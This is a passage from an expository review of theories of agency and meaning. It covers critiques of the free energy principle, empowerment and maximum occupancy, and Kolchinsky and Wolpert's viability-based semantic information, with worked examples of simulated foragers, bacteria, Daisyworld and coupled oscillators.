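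Their other criticism is that the theory works out how a system changes on average when its blanket is in a given state, and treats this as a guide to how the expected state of a particular system will change. Suppose we recorded every time someone's skin was at a certain high temperature. On average, their body might be cooling down at those moments. But when they are coming down with flu, it will be getting hotter, and the average doesn't show this because it ignores what happened earlier. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that, in the systems they studied, the slope of the free energy gives no useful information about how an individual system will behave.

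In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about this kind of average, but they say Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret how surprise and free energy are related, especially where each reaches its minimum.

The 2022 account by Friston and colleagues handles the problem of the blanket's past better because it considers whole histories as well as present states. Given where everything started and the blanket's entire history, including when the channel opened, the histories of the inside and the outside are independent. This follows from the condition about influence alone, so it doesn't need the narrow range of settings. But in this version "typical" describes a path, and the most likely path is simply the one a system, even a falling stone, would follow without random disturbances.

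Most of this dispute is about when a system can be described as minimising free energy. Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms don't affect models that assume from the start that an agent does so, as many models in neuroscience do. Even a flawless proof that the description applies would not show that what is typical for a system is good for it.

### What a steady state leaves out

In her 2025 book *A Drive to Survive*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave objects that steady-state descriptions leave out what is distinctive about metabolism. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite her in arguing that one can't tell from these descriptions which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints.

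A shop dummy with an electric heater inside it illustrates the problem. The heater could hold the dummy at 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, giving its temperature the same distribution, surprise and entropy as a person's. But a person's warmth comes from burning food, and the same chemistry also rebuilds the body. The heater doesn't rebuild the dummy's plastic, and someone else has to supply its electricity.

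Defenders of the principle could reply that temperature is only one variable, and that a fuller description would include the person's chemistry. This would separate the two cases, but the distinction would rest on which processes depend on which, as it does in the organisational accounts, rather than on entropy.

Death causes the same difficulty here as it did for attractors, because over two centuries a person ends up in the states of a dead body. Friston and colleagues require the distribution to stay the same only over the timescale in question, so they can choose a timescale that ends before death. Such choices are normal in physics, but here the choice determines whether the preferred state is life or decay.

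### Grading goals by foresight

Beni and Friston accept that goals are everywhere, and they answer the worry that the principle covers too much by distinguishing grades of goal-directedness. They count a cup of hot tea cooling toward room temperature as goal-directed in a basic sense, along with evolution and the weather. None of these involves a model of what would happen if the system acted differently. The tea's rate of cooling, for example, depends only on the current difference between its temperature and the room's.

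Beni and Friston contrast this with a person who adds cold milk to her tea. She has a model of the consequences of her possible actions, so she can compare them before acting. Drinking the tea now might scald her tongue, but she could take a careful sip to find out how hot it is. In the theory's terms, she minimises *expected free energy*, which is the surprise an action is likely to bring minus the information it is likely to provide. Beni and Friston use "temporal depth" for how far such a model extends in time. On this view, they write, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

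This is a sensible way to distinguish planning from simpler behaviour. But the tea is an odd case for the bottom of the scale, because it is moving toward equilibrium with the room, the state Schrödinger identified with death. If moving toward equilibrium is a basic form of goal-directedness, then staying in a few low-entropy states is not what makes a system goal-directed.

Foresight also seems to be different from having a goal of one's own. A heating system that switches on according to tomorrow's weather forecast would presumably rank higher on a scale of temporal depth than a bacterium, because it responds to conditions further ahead. Yet the heating system's target comes from the householder, while nobody chose the bacterium's. A bacterium that responds only to its present surroundings would rank close to the tea, although, unlike the tea, it depends on its own activity.

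### Keeping options open

Other researchers have proposed almost the opposite principle, that agents should keep as many possibilities open as they can. Kiefer compares two versions of this idea with active inference.

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes:

empowerment = max I(actions; later observations)

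Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. Suppose an agent in a corridor can step left, step right or stay put, and can see where it ends up. In the middle of the corridor, its three actions lead to three different places, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At the end of the corridor, stepping into the wall has the same result as staying put, so its empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the floor were so slippery that the agent ended up somewhere random whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero, however many places it might reach. Empowerment is also zero for a dead agent or a stone.

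The *maximum occupancy principle*, from Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues, goes further by rewarding an agent for the variety of its actions and of the states they lead to, with later steps usually counting for less. Survival is valuable only because a dead agent can't vary its actions. For example, suppose only the variety of actions counts, an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that lives forever gets a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 bits, while one that dies after three steps gets 2.71 bits. The agent therefore has a reason to look for food, even though food itself isn't rewarded.

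Friston's agents minimise entropy and these agents maximise it, but the entropies are of different things, so the theories need not conflict. For example, a person can keep their temperature within half a degree while doing something different every day. Kiefer argues that all three theories are versions of *constrained entropy maximisation*, in which an agent varies what it does as much as possible within certain limits. Under empowerment, the results must remain under the agent's control, and under active inference, the agent must keep observing roughly what it expects to. According to work that Kiefer cites, active inference reduces to empowerment when every course of action is equally risky.

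Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy also relies on such a limit, though a hidden one. Its simulations treat death as a single state in which nothing further happens, so death has zero entropy and the agent avoids it. In reality, dying breaks down the boundary between a body and its surroundings, which leaves much higher entropy than the living body had. An agent that only maximized entropy should therefore favor death. Kiefer concludes that treating death as a low-entropy state is plausible only in toy cases.

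Supporters of maximum occupancy could answer that only the variety of an agent's actions counts, and that a corpse has no actions, however disordered it becomes. This seems right, and it would lead the agent to avoid death. But it assumes we already know which changes are the agent's actions. The molecules of a decaying body move in countless ways, but this movement earns no reward because the modeller divided the world into an agent and its environment before the simulation began.

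## Which information matters to the system itself?

A stone and a bacterium both carry information about their surroundings, but only the bacterium seems to need it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert built a theory to measure this difference by working out which correlations between a system and its surroundings help keep the system's entropy low.

### The rock, the hurricane and the bird

They introduce the theory with thought experiments. In each one, we imagine a large collection of systems, each in its own surroundings, and randomly reassign the systems to those surroundings.

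Suppose the systems are rocks in fields, and we check on them after a year. Before we shuffle the rocks between fields, a rock's state carries information about its field, since a mossy rock probably comes from a damp field. Shuffling destroys this correlation. But rocks change so slowly that about as many will have crumbled after a year as if we had left them in place.

Now suppose the systems are hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer, and we check on them after an hour. Unlike a rock, a hurricane depends on a constant flow of energy from the warm sea to the cold air above. But a hurricane that swaps places with another still has warm water below and cold air above, so an hour later it is about as intact as it would have been without the swap. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, similarly suggest that hurricanes may be able to stay out of equilibrium without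 any semantic information about their environments.

The last example is a bird that stores food and remembers where. If we swap these birds between forests, each bird's memory is as detailed as before but describes the wrong forest, and more of the birds will starve over the following year. The correlation between a bird's brain and its forest therefore has high value for the bird, while the rock's and the hurricane's correlations have low value for them.

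The hurricane result applies to a particular collection, not to hurricanes in general. A hurricane moved onto dry land would soon die out, but the shuffle only exchanges surroundings that hurricanes in the collection already had. It keeps the same range of systems and surroundings and breaks only the link between them. If the collection also included stretches of land with no hurricane over them, the shuffle would put some hurricanes on land, and the correlation between hurricanes and warm water would be valuable.

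The example also shows that a system can be precarious without using information to survive. A hurricane is precarious because it will cease to exist if the energy stops flowing but, unlike the bird, it doesn't survive by responding to information about where the energy is.

### Scrambling all of the correlation

To measure this, we first divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and choose a timescale τ, such as the year for the birds. We also need a probability p(x₀, y₀) for each combination of starting states, and a rule for how the system and environment change together.

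Kolchinsky and Wolpert then need a viability function, a number that measures how far the system still exists at time τ. They choose negative entropy:

V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

As entropy rises, this number falls, and so does the system's best possible chance of being in a viable state. Other viability functions would fit into the theory in the same way.

*Full scrambling* replaces the actual starting distribution with one in which the system and the environment are independent:

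p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

Each state of the system is as likely as before, and so is each state of the environment. Only the pairing has changed. We then let the system and environment run from both starting distributions, under the same rule, and compare the results at time τ. The difference is the *viability value of information*:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

The value is positive if the correlation helps the system stay intact, and it can also be negative. It is close to zero for the rock.

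Full scrambling shows how much all the correlation together contributes to survival, but not which part of it matters. Suppose food is in one of two places and a system's state indicates which. The system also carries 1,000 bits of information about its environment that make no difference to its survival. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits at once, so we can't tell from the result that a single bit was responsible for the whole effect.

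*Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality* (McGregor, 2025) gives a good example of a correlation that has no effect on a system's behaviour. Alice swallows a capsule containing a piece of paper with a number on it, then hears the same number and does a calculation with it. An observer could learn the number as reliably by looking inside her stomach as by reading it from her brain after she hears it. But she would still give the right answer if we swapped the capsule for one with a different number, and would not if we swapped her memory of the number.

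### Scrambling part of it

To find the part that matters, we can scramble some of the correlation and keep the rest. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do this by *coarse-graining*, which means sorting the possible states of the environment into groups. If φ(y₀) is the group that contains y₀, the new relation between system and environment is

p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀))

We swap birds only between forests in the same group. A bird's memory then still shows which group its forest belongs to, but not which forest in the group it is. Nothing changes if every forest has a group to itself, and we get full scrambling if all the forests are in one group. A University of Rochester article describes a milder hypothetical disturbance, in which such a bird is moved 100 feet within its own forest. It might still know which part of the forest to search, but not exactly where.

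Each way of grouping the states leaves some amount of information and results in some level of viability. Two groupings can leave the same number of bits but preserve different facts, one useful and the other useless. For each amount of information, we therefore take the grouping with the highest viability. Plotting these values gives the *information/viability curve*, which shows how well the system could do with each amount of information.

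We can then look for groupings that leave viability exactly as it was. The one that preserves the least information is the *optimal intervention*. It is optimal only in the sense that it removes as much correlation as possible without affecting viability. Since any further scrambling would change the system's viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert count everything that remains as semantic information:

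S = the mutual information that remains under the optimal intervention

They also define *semantic efficiency* as S divided by the total mutual information. In the example with 1,001 bits, the optimal intervention preserves the bit about the food and destroys the other 1,000. The system therefore has 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.1 per cent.

### Five places to look for food

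Kolchinsky and Wolpert work through the theory with a simple simulated agent. It lives on a row of five locations and starts at location 3 with its energy store full. A single piece of food is equally likely to be at any of the five locations. The agent has an internal "target", which always starts as the food's true location.

At each step, the agent moves toward its target. If it comes within one location of the food, it eats and refills its store. Otherwise its store drops by one unit, so a full agent runs out after five steps without food. It then enters a "dead" state, which it has almost no chance of leaving. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, because there are far more ways of being dead than alive. They measure viability at step 5.

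The target identifies one of five equally likely locations, so the correlation at the start is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But from location 3 the agent can already reach food at 2, 3 or 4. It eats immediately in all these cases, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. It does need to know if the food is at 1 or 5, because then it has to move the right way. The optimal intervention therefore has three groups, with locations 2, 3 and 4 together and locations 1 and 5 on their own. The information that remains is

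S = 0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.6 log₂ (5/3) + 0.2 log₂ 5 ≈ 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

The semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

To estimate the viability value, suppose we scramble the target completely. There are now 25 equally likely combinations of food and target. If the food is at 1, the agent reaches it when the target is 1 or 2, because moving to location 2 brings it close enough, but misses it when the target is 3, 4 or 5. If the food is at 5, the agent misses it when the target is 1, 2 or 3. So in 6 of the 25 combinations, the agent misses food that it would have reached with the right target. If each of these agents ends up in the dead state, the average entropy rises by about

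6/25 × 100 = 24 bits

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own figure is lower, about 22.1 bits, probably because their model gives the food a small chance of disappearing at each step, so even an agent with the right target sometimes misses it.

We can count the missed meals for other groupings in the same way. This table shows the best grouping for several amounts of information, ignoring the chance that the food disappears:

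| Groups of locations | Information left | Agents that miss food they would have reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 2.32 bits | 0% |
| 1 / 2, 3, 4 / 5 | 1.37 bits | 0% |
| 1, 2 / 3, 4, 5 | 0.97 bits | 6.7% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 / 5 | 0.72 bits | 10% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 bits | 24% |

An agent that could only tell the ends from the middle (1, 5 / 2, 3, 4) would also have 0.97 bits. But when the food was at one end, it would go to the wrong end half the time, so 20 per cent of such agents would miss their food, rather than 6.7 per cent.

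However, most of these agents die even with the right target. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's graph, their viability at step 5 is around −60 bits or lower. Each dead agent contributes about 100 bits of entropy, so more than half must already be dead. This is probably because there is only one meal. An agent that starts next to the food eats it while its store is still full and gains almost nothing, whereas an agent that has to walk to the food eats later and lasts longer. In this model, information improves an agent's odds of being alive at a particular moment, but no agent survives for long.

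### What a state is about

The optimal intervention also gives an account of meaning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the *semantic content* of a system's state as the probabilities of the environment's states, given that state, under the optimal intervention:

content of x₀ = p̂(y₀ | x₀)

For the bird, this would include the probabilities of different hiding places, given the state of its brain. For the simulated agent, we can calculate it exactly. If the agent's target is 1, the food must be at 1. If the target is 2, the food is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4. Someone who read the agent's memory before any scrambling would learn that the food was at 2, but for the agent, the state means only that the food is somewhere in the middle.

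Some states therefore carry more semantic information than others. A target of 1 or 5 narrows five possibilities to one, which gives 2.32 bits, while a target of 2, 3 or 4 narrows them to three, which gives 0.74 bits. The average over the five targets is 1.37 bits.

Philosophers disagree about whether the inner state of a frog that snaps at small dark spots represents flies. Suppose 95 per cent of the spots in its pond are flies, the rest are pellets, and the frog can't tell them apart. On this account, the content of the frog's state would be a 95 per cent probability of a fly and a 5 per cent probability of a pellet. This answer is precise and doesn't depend on what happened to the frog's ancestors. But it includes the pellets in what the state is about, so it doesn't imply that a frog snapping at a pellet has made a mistake.

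Content can also be ambiguous when information is redundant. Suppose a bird has two stores of food, each of which could be in either of two trees, and remembers the right tree for both. It needs only one store and has time to look for the second if it fails to find the first. The bird has 2 bits of information. If we scramble its memory of either store, it still finds the other and does just as well. If we scramble both memories, it finds nothing one time in four. The bird therefore has 1 bit of semantic information, but there are two optimal interventions, each preserving a different memory. Whether the bird's brain state is about the first store or the second depends on which intervention we choose.

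Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this and treat it as a sign of redundancy. That seems reasonable for the amount of information, which is 1 bit either way. But McGregor points out that we then can't speak of "the" semantic content of a state, and thinks the idea needs more work.

McGregor also objects that the theory ignores the form in which a system holds information. In his example, Alice hears a number and has to multiply it by 317. Once she has heard the number, her brain state determines the answer, because each number has only one product with 317. If semantic information is measured by how well she does the task, her state has the same amount of it, with the same content, before and after she multiplies. But the theory then misses an important change, which is that she is ready to say the answer only after multiplying.

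A shorter timescale would partly answer this objection. If Alice had to reply within a second, remembering 245 would not help her, but having already worked out 77,665 would. Scrambling her state would then matter only after she had done the multiplication. This distinguishes the two states by what each lets her do within the time limit, but it still doesn't describe how her brain holds the number.

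### Is the information worth its cost?

Acquiring information takes energy. By Landauer's principle, lowering a system's entropy by one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Creating one bit of correlation between a system and its environment takes at least the same amount of work.

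A bit of information can bring a system far more energy than the bit takes to acquire. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of usable energy in one of two places, and a system that has time to visit only one of them. One bit is enough for the system to always find the hamburger. If it goes without the bit, it saves the tiny amount of energy needed to acquire it but misses the hamburger half the time, losing 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature, that is enough energy to acquire more than 10²⁶ bits.

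They compare benefit and cost with the *thermodynamic multiplier*:

κ = ΔV / I(X₀; Y₀)

The numerator of the multiplier κ is the viability value of the information. The denominator is the total mutual information, which equals the number of bits by which the system could have reduced its own entropy with the same minimum work. For the agent with five locations, κ is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. If the agent had only the 1.37 bits that matter to it, κ would be about 16. Useless information therefore lowers κ, and a system scores higher if it collects only what it needs.

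The figure of 9.5 depends heavily on how the model represents death. If the dead state had an entropy of 1,000 bits instead of 100, the viability value and the multiplier would both be roughly ten times larger, but the semantic information would still be 1.37 bits. So the multiplier for this agent illustrates the definition but doesn't measure the value of information to a real organism.

The multiplier also counts only the minimum energy that physics requires to set up the correlation, whereas a cell's sensors may use far more. The system might use none of its own energy if the environment or an experimenter set up the correlation. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest using the actual amount of energy where we can measure it, for example by counting the ATP molecules that a cell uses.

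The theory also simplifies scrambling by assuming that the energy of interaction between the system and the environment is negligible. This assumption fails for compass needles, for example, because they line up with the magnetic field around them and turning them away takes energy. Scrambling their directions would add energy as well as remove information, so any later change might be due to the energy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge this problem and suggest that future versions of the theory could allow only interventions that leave the energy roughly unchanged.

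### Information gained along the way

So far, all the scrambling has happened at the start. This measures what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call *stored semantic information*. It suits the bird, which already remembers where its food is, but not a bacterium that starts with no information about where the sugar is and finds out by swimming.

For this they use *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the environment's present state reveals about the system's next state, beyond what the system's present state already reveals:

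T(Y_t → X_{t+1}) = I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t)

Suppose sugar appears at random on the left or the right of a bacterium each minute, and the bacterium always detects which side it is on. The bacterium gains 1 bit every minute, so the transfer entropy over ten minutes is 10 bits. Its state at the start could contain at most 1 bit about where the sugar was then, and that bit would soon be out of date. If the sugar never moved, the bacterium would gain 1 bit in the first minute and nothing after that, although its state would remain correlated with the sugar's position.

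To find the *observed semantic information*, we leave the starting distribution alone and scramble the system's response at each step:

p̂(x_{t+1} | x_t, y_t) = p̂(x_{t+1} | x_t, φ(y_t))

The system now responds only to which group the environment's state is in, while the environment responds to the system as before. We apply this rule at the first step, update the probabilities for the system and environment, and repeat until time τ. We again look for the grouping that preserves the least information while leaving viability unchanged. The observed semantic information is the transfer entropy that remains under that grouping, added up over all the steps.

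If we scrambled the bacterium's responses completely, it would still swim, but it would be as likely to go left as right, regardless of where the sugar was. There is some evidence that transfer entropy is the right quantity for chemotaxis. According to *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), which summarises a talk by Maurizio Magarini, in models of bacteria, survival is more closely related to transfer entropy than to mutual information, and bacteria don't need to maximise mutual information to survive as well as possible.

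Kolchinsky and Wolpert think this defines *observation* as information that a system gains from its surroundings and uses to maintain itself. Physical things that come into contact usually become correlated, as a stone does with the weather, but only some of them observe anything under this definition. The same method could also cover information that the surroundings gain about the system. For example, someone with diabetes may depend on an artificial pancreas, which measures their blood glucose and delivers insulin. The device is part of the person's environment, and its information about the person helps keep them alive.

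However, the definition seems to include systems that observe nothing. Suppose we scatter stones at random, so that half land on quiet ground and half on a road where traffic crushes 10 per cent of the remaining stones each day. After 100 days, about half the stones are intact, nearly all of them on the quiet ground. If we scramble the transfer entropy, what happens to a stone each day no longer depends on where it is, so every stone faces the average risk of 5 per cent a day, and fewer than 1 per cent are intact after 100 days. The transfer entropy therefore has a high viability value for the stones, although they neither sense the traffic nor respond to it.

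This happens because transfer entropy includes every way the environment affects a system, even crushing it. We could avoid the problem by scrambling only what comes through the system's senses. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) did this in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* by adding noise to a simulated forager's sense of direction. But someone then has to decide which parts of a system are its senses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider it an advantage that their theory doesn't need to distinguish senses from other parts, because doing so may be hard or impossible for some systems.

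### Can information be mistaken?

A theory of meaning should allow for error, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert think theirs does, because the viability value can be negative. They imagine a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it, and so would be better off without this information.

They also simulated this with the five locations. The new agent moves away from its target until it reaches the end of the row. If the food is at 1, an agent with the right target goes to 5 and never eats. If we scramble the target, the agent sometimes flees from the wrong place and reaches the food by accident. The information has a viability value of about −13.7 bits and a multiplier of about −5.9. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because this measure includes every bit that makes a difference, whether good or bad.

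This agent's target is always correct. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, a target of 1 has the same content for this agent as for the food-seeking agent: the food is at 1. The agent seems to have accurate information and to use it badly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a negative value as a way for a system to "misrepresent" the world, which is a different kind of failure.

The viability value is also an average over the whole collection, so it can't identify a single mistake. A frog that usually catches flies benefits from its information overall, even on the day it swallows a pellet. Another of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures seems better suited to such cases. *Pointwise semantic information* applies to one state of the system and one state of the environment:

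log₂ [ p̂(x₀, y₀) / (p̂(x₀) p̂(y₀)) ]

Pointwise information is negative if two states occur together less often than they would by chance. Suppose a bird's food is equally likely to be in either of two trees, and the bird remembers the right tree nine times out of ten. The pointwise information is about 0.85 bits when its memory is right and about −2.32 bits when it is wrong. The average is about 0.53 bits, so the bird's memory is informative on the whole, but we can still call it misleading in a particular case.

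Unlike mutual information, semantic information is asymmetric, because it depends on which system's survival we measure. A bacterium in a sugar solution can have semantic information about the solution, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't expect the solution to have any about the bacterium.

Their own model doesn't quite support this. Suppose we treat the food in the five locations as the system and the agent as its environment. When the agent has the right target, it always eats the food, so the food's final state is certain and its entropy is zero. When we scramble the target, the agent leaves the food uneaten 24 per cent of the time, equally often at locations 1 and 5, and the entropy rises to about 1 bit. The correlation is therefore worth about 1 bit to the food, compared with 22.1 bits to the agent. The measure is asymmetric, as it should be, but it also implies that the food benefits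 from being found and eaten. This happens because food that is always gone has very low entropy, and the measure uses negative entropy as viability. A viability function that measured whether the food still existed would give the opposite result.

### When tiny effects count in full

The optimal intervention has to leave viability exactly as it was, so the amount of semantic information is very sensitive to small effects. If each of the 1,000 useless bits in the system with 1 useful bit turned out to improve its chance of survival by one in a trillion, destroying any of them would change its viability. Its semantic information would rise from 1 bit to 1,001, and its efficiency from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent, although almost nothing about the system would have changed.

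Kolchinsky and Wolpert round the viability and information values in their simulation to five decimal places so that numerical errors don't have this effect. For a realistic system, rounding may not be enough. Sowinski and colleagues found that even a little noise in their forager's sense of direction shortened its life very slightly, because it took a slightly longer path to its food. A perfect sense of direction carries infinitely many bits, since specifying an exact angle takes infinitely many digits. If every improvement in accuracy helps a little, the exact standard would count all of those bits as semantic. Sowinski and colleagues instead looked for the point where more noise begins to shorten the forager's life sharply.

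Allowing a small loss of viability solves the problem, but someone then has to decide how small, and the choice can matter even in the simplest model. If we accept that one agent in ten will miss its food, the agent with five locations needs to know only whether the food is at location 5, and its semantic information falls from 1.37 bits to 0.72.

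## What has the causal test found when applied?

There are 52 ways to sort five locations into groups, few enough for Kolchinsky and Wolpert to check them all for their simulated agent. For ten locations there are 115,975, and for a realistic organism a complete search is infeasible. Most researchers who have since applied the theory instead pick one way of degrading the information a system receives, gradually increase the degradation, and look for the point where the system starts to do worse. So far they have done this with simulations and other calculations, not with living things.

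### A forager with a noisy sense of direction

The most thorough application is to a forager that Sowinski and colleagues simulated in 2023. The forager moves at a constant speed around a large square, where pieces of food appear at random places and later disappear. It burns energy at a steady rate and dies when its store runs out. It detects food within a distance R and collects food within a smaller distance r. When it detects a piece of food, it turns toward the food and travels in a straight line until it collects something.

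In the main simulations, r is 1 and R is 4. Pieces of food are about 3.2 units apart on average. Each one refills a tenth of the forager's store, and a full store lasts 20 units of travel. The viability function is the forager's expected lifetime, so the results don't depend on how much entropy a dead agent has.

Sowinski and colleagues then add noise to the forager's sense of direction. At noise level η, its heading is wrong by a random angle of up to 180η degrees to either side. It heads straight for the food if η is 0 and sets off in a completely random direction if η is 1. The information it gains from each sighting is the transfer entropy

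T = log₂(1/η)

If η is 1/4, for example, the error is at most 45 degrees either way. The sighting narrows the forager's heading to a quarter of the circle, which provides 2 bits of information.

They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels, each starting with a half-full store. With little noise, the runs averaged about 750 time steps, about 15 times as long as a full store lasts without food. A forager with a random sense of direction still bumps into food by accident. In the time a full store lasts without food, it sweeps a strip 20 units long and 2 units wide, which contains four pieces of food on average. It gains 0.4 of a store from them while burning a whole one, a net loss of 0.6, so its half-full store lasts 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, of that time. The simulations agree closely with this kind of calculation.

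Between these extremes, the forager's lifetime stays nearly constant as the noise increases, then drops steeply once the noise passes a critical level. Sowinski and colleagues call the amount of information at that point the *semantic threshold*.

The threshold follows from the geometry. Suppose the forager detects food at the edge of its range and sets off at an angle θ to the correct direction. The closest it comes to the food is R sin θ, so it collects the food if

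R sin θ ≤ r

The largest error that noise η can cause is πη radians. The forager never misses if even this error is small enough, so the critical noise level is given by

sin(πη_c) = r/R

and the threshold is

T_c = log₂(1/η_c) = log₂ π − log₂ sin⁻¹(r/R)

Sowinski and colleagues give this formula. With r = 1 and R = 4, the largest harmless error is about 14.5 degrees, the critical noise level is about 0.080, and the threshold is about 3.64 bits per sighting, roughly the information needed to tell 12 or 13 directions apart.

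The same geometry gives the chance that the forager reaches a piece of food it has detected at the edge of its range:

| Largest error in direction | Information per sighting | Chance of reaching the food |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0 bits | 8% |
| 90° | 1 bit | 16% |
| 45° | 2 bits | 32% |
| 22.5° | 3 bits | 64% |
| 14.5° | 3.64 bits | 100% |
| 11.25° | 4 bits | 100% |

Each extra bit doubles the chance until it reaches 100 per cent, after which more bits can't improve it. This helps to explain the behaviour of *viability per bit*, dV/dT, which Sowinski and colleagues introduced to measure the increase in lifetime per small increase in information. It is low for a very noisy sensor, peaks near the threshold, and falls again beyond it.

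The plateau slopes slightly because a noisy forager makes detours. If the food is 4 units away, a forager with perfect aim travels 3 units before it can collect the food. An error of 5 degrees increases this to about 3.05 units, and an error of 14.5 degrees to about 3.87. Sowinski and colleagues use these detours to calculate a lower limit on the forager's lifetime. For r = 1 and R = 4, a forager at the threshold should live at least about 96 per cent as long as one with perfect aim.

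They found the same threshold when they changed the forager's speed, and a curve of the same shape when they used the median lifetime instead of the mean. They also tried three other ways of searching: wandering at random, alternating between searching and travelling, and a "Lévy walk", in which the forager's speed varies and is occasionally very high. Searching in straight lines gave the longest lifetimes and the Lévy walk the shortest, but the threshold didn't change. This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because all four kinds of forager do the same thing once they have detected food, and the noise affects them only then.

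The threshold also depends on the forager never rechecking its direction, a limitation few real animals share. If it misses its target, it keeps going until it happens to run into another piece of food. If it could take a second bearing on the way, it could probably manage with a much rougher first one. The noise is also the same for all food, although food 2 units away requires an accuracy of only 30 degrees, or about 2.58 bits. Scrambling that removed more information about nearby food than about distant food might therefore leave the forager just as well off with fewer than 3.64 bits on average.

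### A bacterium that counts its food

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, object that the forager moves too simply to represent a bacterium and that the model assumes perfect knowledge of where the nearest food is. "MC" stands for molecular communication, which uses chemicals to carry messages. Their simulated bacterium lives on a 10-by-10 grid and can only count the nutrients on its own square and the eight around it, up to a maximum of 9. If the count is zero or has fallen since the last step, the bacterium moves in a random direction. Otherwise it keeps going the same way. It starves after 20 steps without food, and the nutrient source keeps moving.

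The intervention limits how high the bacterium can count. If it can only count to 2, it can't detect a drop from five nutrients to three, so it keeps moving away from the food. Brand and colleagues measure viability as the share of bacteria still alive after a given number of steps, using 20,000 runs.

They also relax Kolchinsky and Wolpert's requirement that viability stay exactly the same. They define the semantic information as the smallest transfer entropy for which

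V(scrambled) ≥ (1 − ε) V(actual)

and set the tolerance ε to 0.1. If 80 per cent of normal bacteria survive, for example, a limit on counting is acceptable as long as at least 72 per cent survive. With no tolerance, chance differences between simulation runs could decide the answer.

After 200 steps, a bacterium that could count to 3 met this standard when the source released one nutrient per step. When the source released two or three, the bacterium had to count to 4. Brand and colleagues explain that when there is more food, a bacterium with a low limit reaches it too easily and then misses changes above it.

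The food supply also affected the shape of the curve. When food was plentiful, survival levelled off once transfer entropy was high enough, much as it did for the forager. When food was scarce, survival rose roughly linearly with transfer entropy and there was no plateau to show where useful information ended, so the answer seems to depend mainly on the choice of 10 per cent.

The transfer entropy values are also approximate. There are far too many possible arrangements of nutrients to estimate the probability of each, so Brand and colleagues treated an arrangement of several nutrients as a mixture of arrangements with one nutrient each. Their comparison between bacteria with different limits is probably more reliable than any particular number of bits.

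### Daisies without scrambling

*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) applies the theory to all the life on a planet. It starts from Daisyworld, a simple model in which black daisies warm a planet by absorbing light and white daisies cool it by reflecting light. As the planet's star gets brighter over time, white daisies replace black ones, which keeps the temperature close to the best level for daisies. In the new version, the star's brightness also fluctuates at random.

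The system is the two populations of daisies, and the environment is the star's brightness and the planet's temperature. Viability is the share of the habitable area that daisies cover. Across the simulations, viability was generally higher when the daisies and their environment had more mutual information. It rose sharply at about 2.5 bits and again at about 3.5 bits, where the maximum possible was 4.64. Sowinski and colleagues suggest that daisies might need more information to establish themselves than to survive once established. They warn that the exact figures depend on how they divided the variables into ranges.

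But they left out the scrambling, because the full analysis would have taken too much computation. This is a serious gap, because the daisies' survival could have produced the mutual information, rather than the other way round. On a planet without daisies, both populations are always zero, and something that never varies can't carry information about anything else. Such planets would have no mutual information even if information did nothing to keep daisies alive. A proper test might connect the daisies on one simulated planet to the temperature of another and see whether the daisies died out.

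Sowinski and colleagues compared planets with and without daisies. On planets where daisies did well, their presence usually weakened the link between the star's brightness and the planet's temperature, as we would expect if the daisies were regulating the temperature. This is evidence that the daisies affect the planet, but not that they need information about it. Sowinski and colleagues do not claim to have found a strict semantic threshold, because they did not do a full causal analysis. Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless list Daisyworld in their 2025 review as a case where researchers have identified thresholds like the forager's.

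### Oscillators without a threshold

The review also overstates the findings from a model of coupled oscillators. In *Information-theoretic description of a feedback-control Kuramoto model*, Sowinski, Frank and Ghoshal (2024) scrambled the information in this model but found no threshold.

The Kuramoto model describes a network of oscillators that pull one another into step, like fireflies that begin to flash together. If θᵢ is how far oscillator i has got through its cycle, then

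dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed, σ is the strength of the pull, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if oscillators i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't. When σ is large enough, many of the oscillators synchronise. Sowinski and colleagues were thinking of epileptic seizures, in which large numbers of neurons synchronise, so they added an agent that tries to prevent this. It hops at random between linked oscillators, compares each one with the average of its neighbours, and pushes it further from that average.

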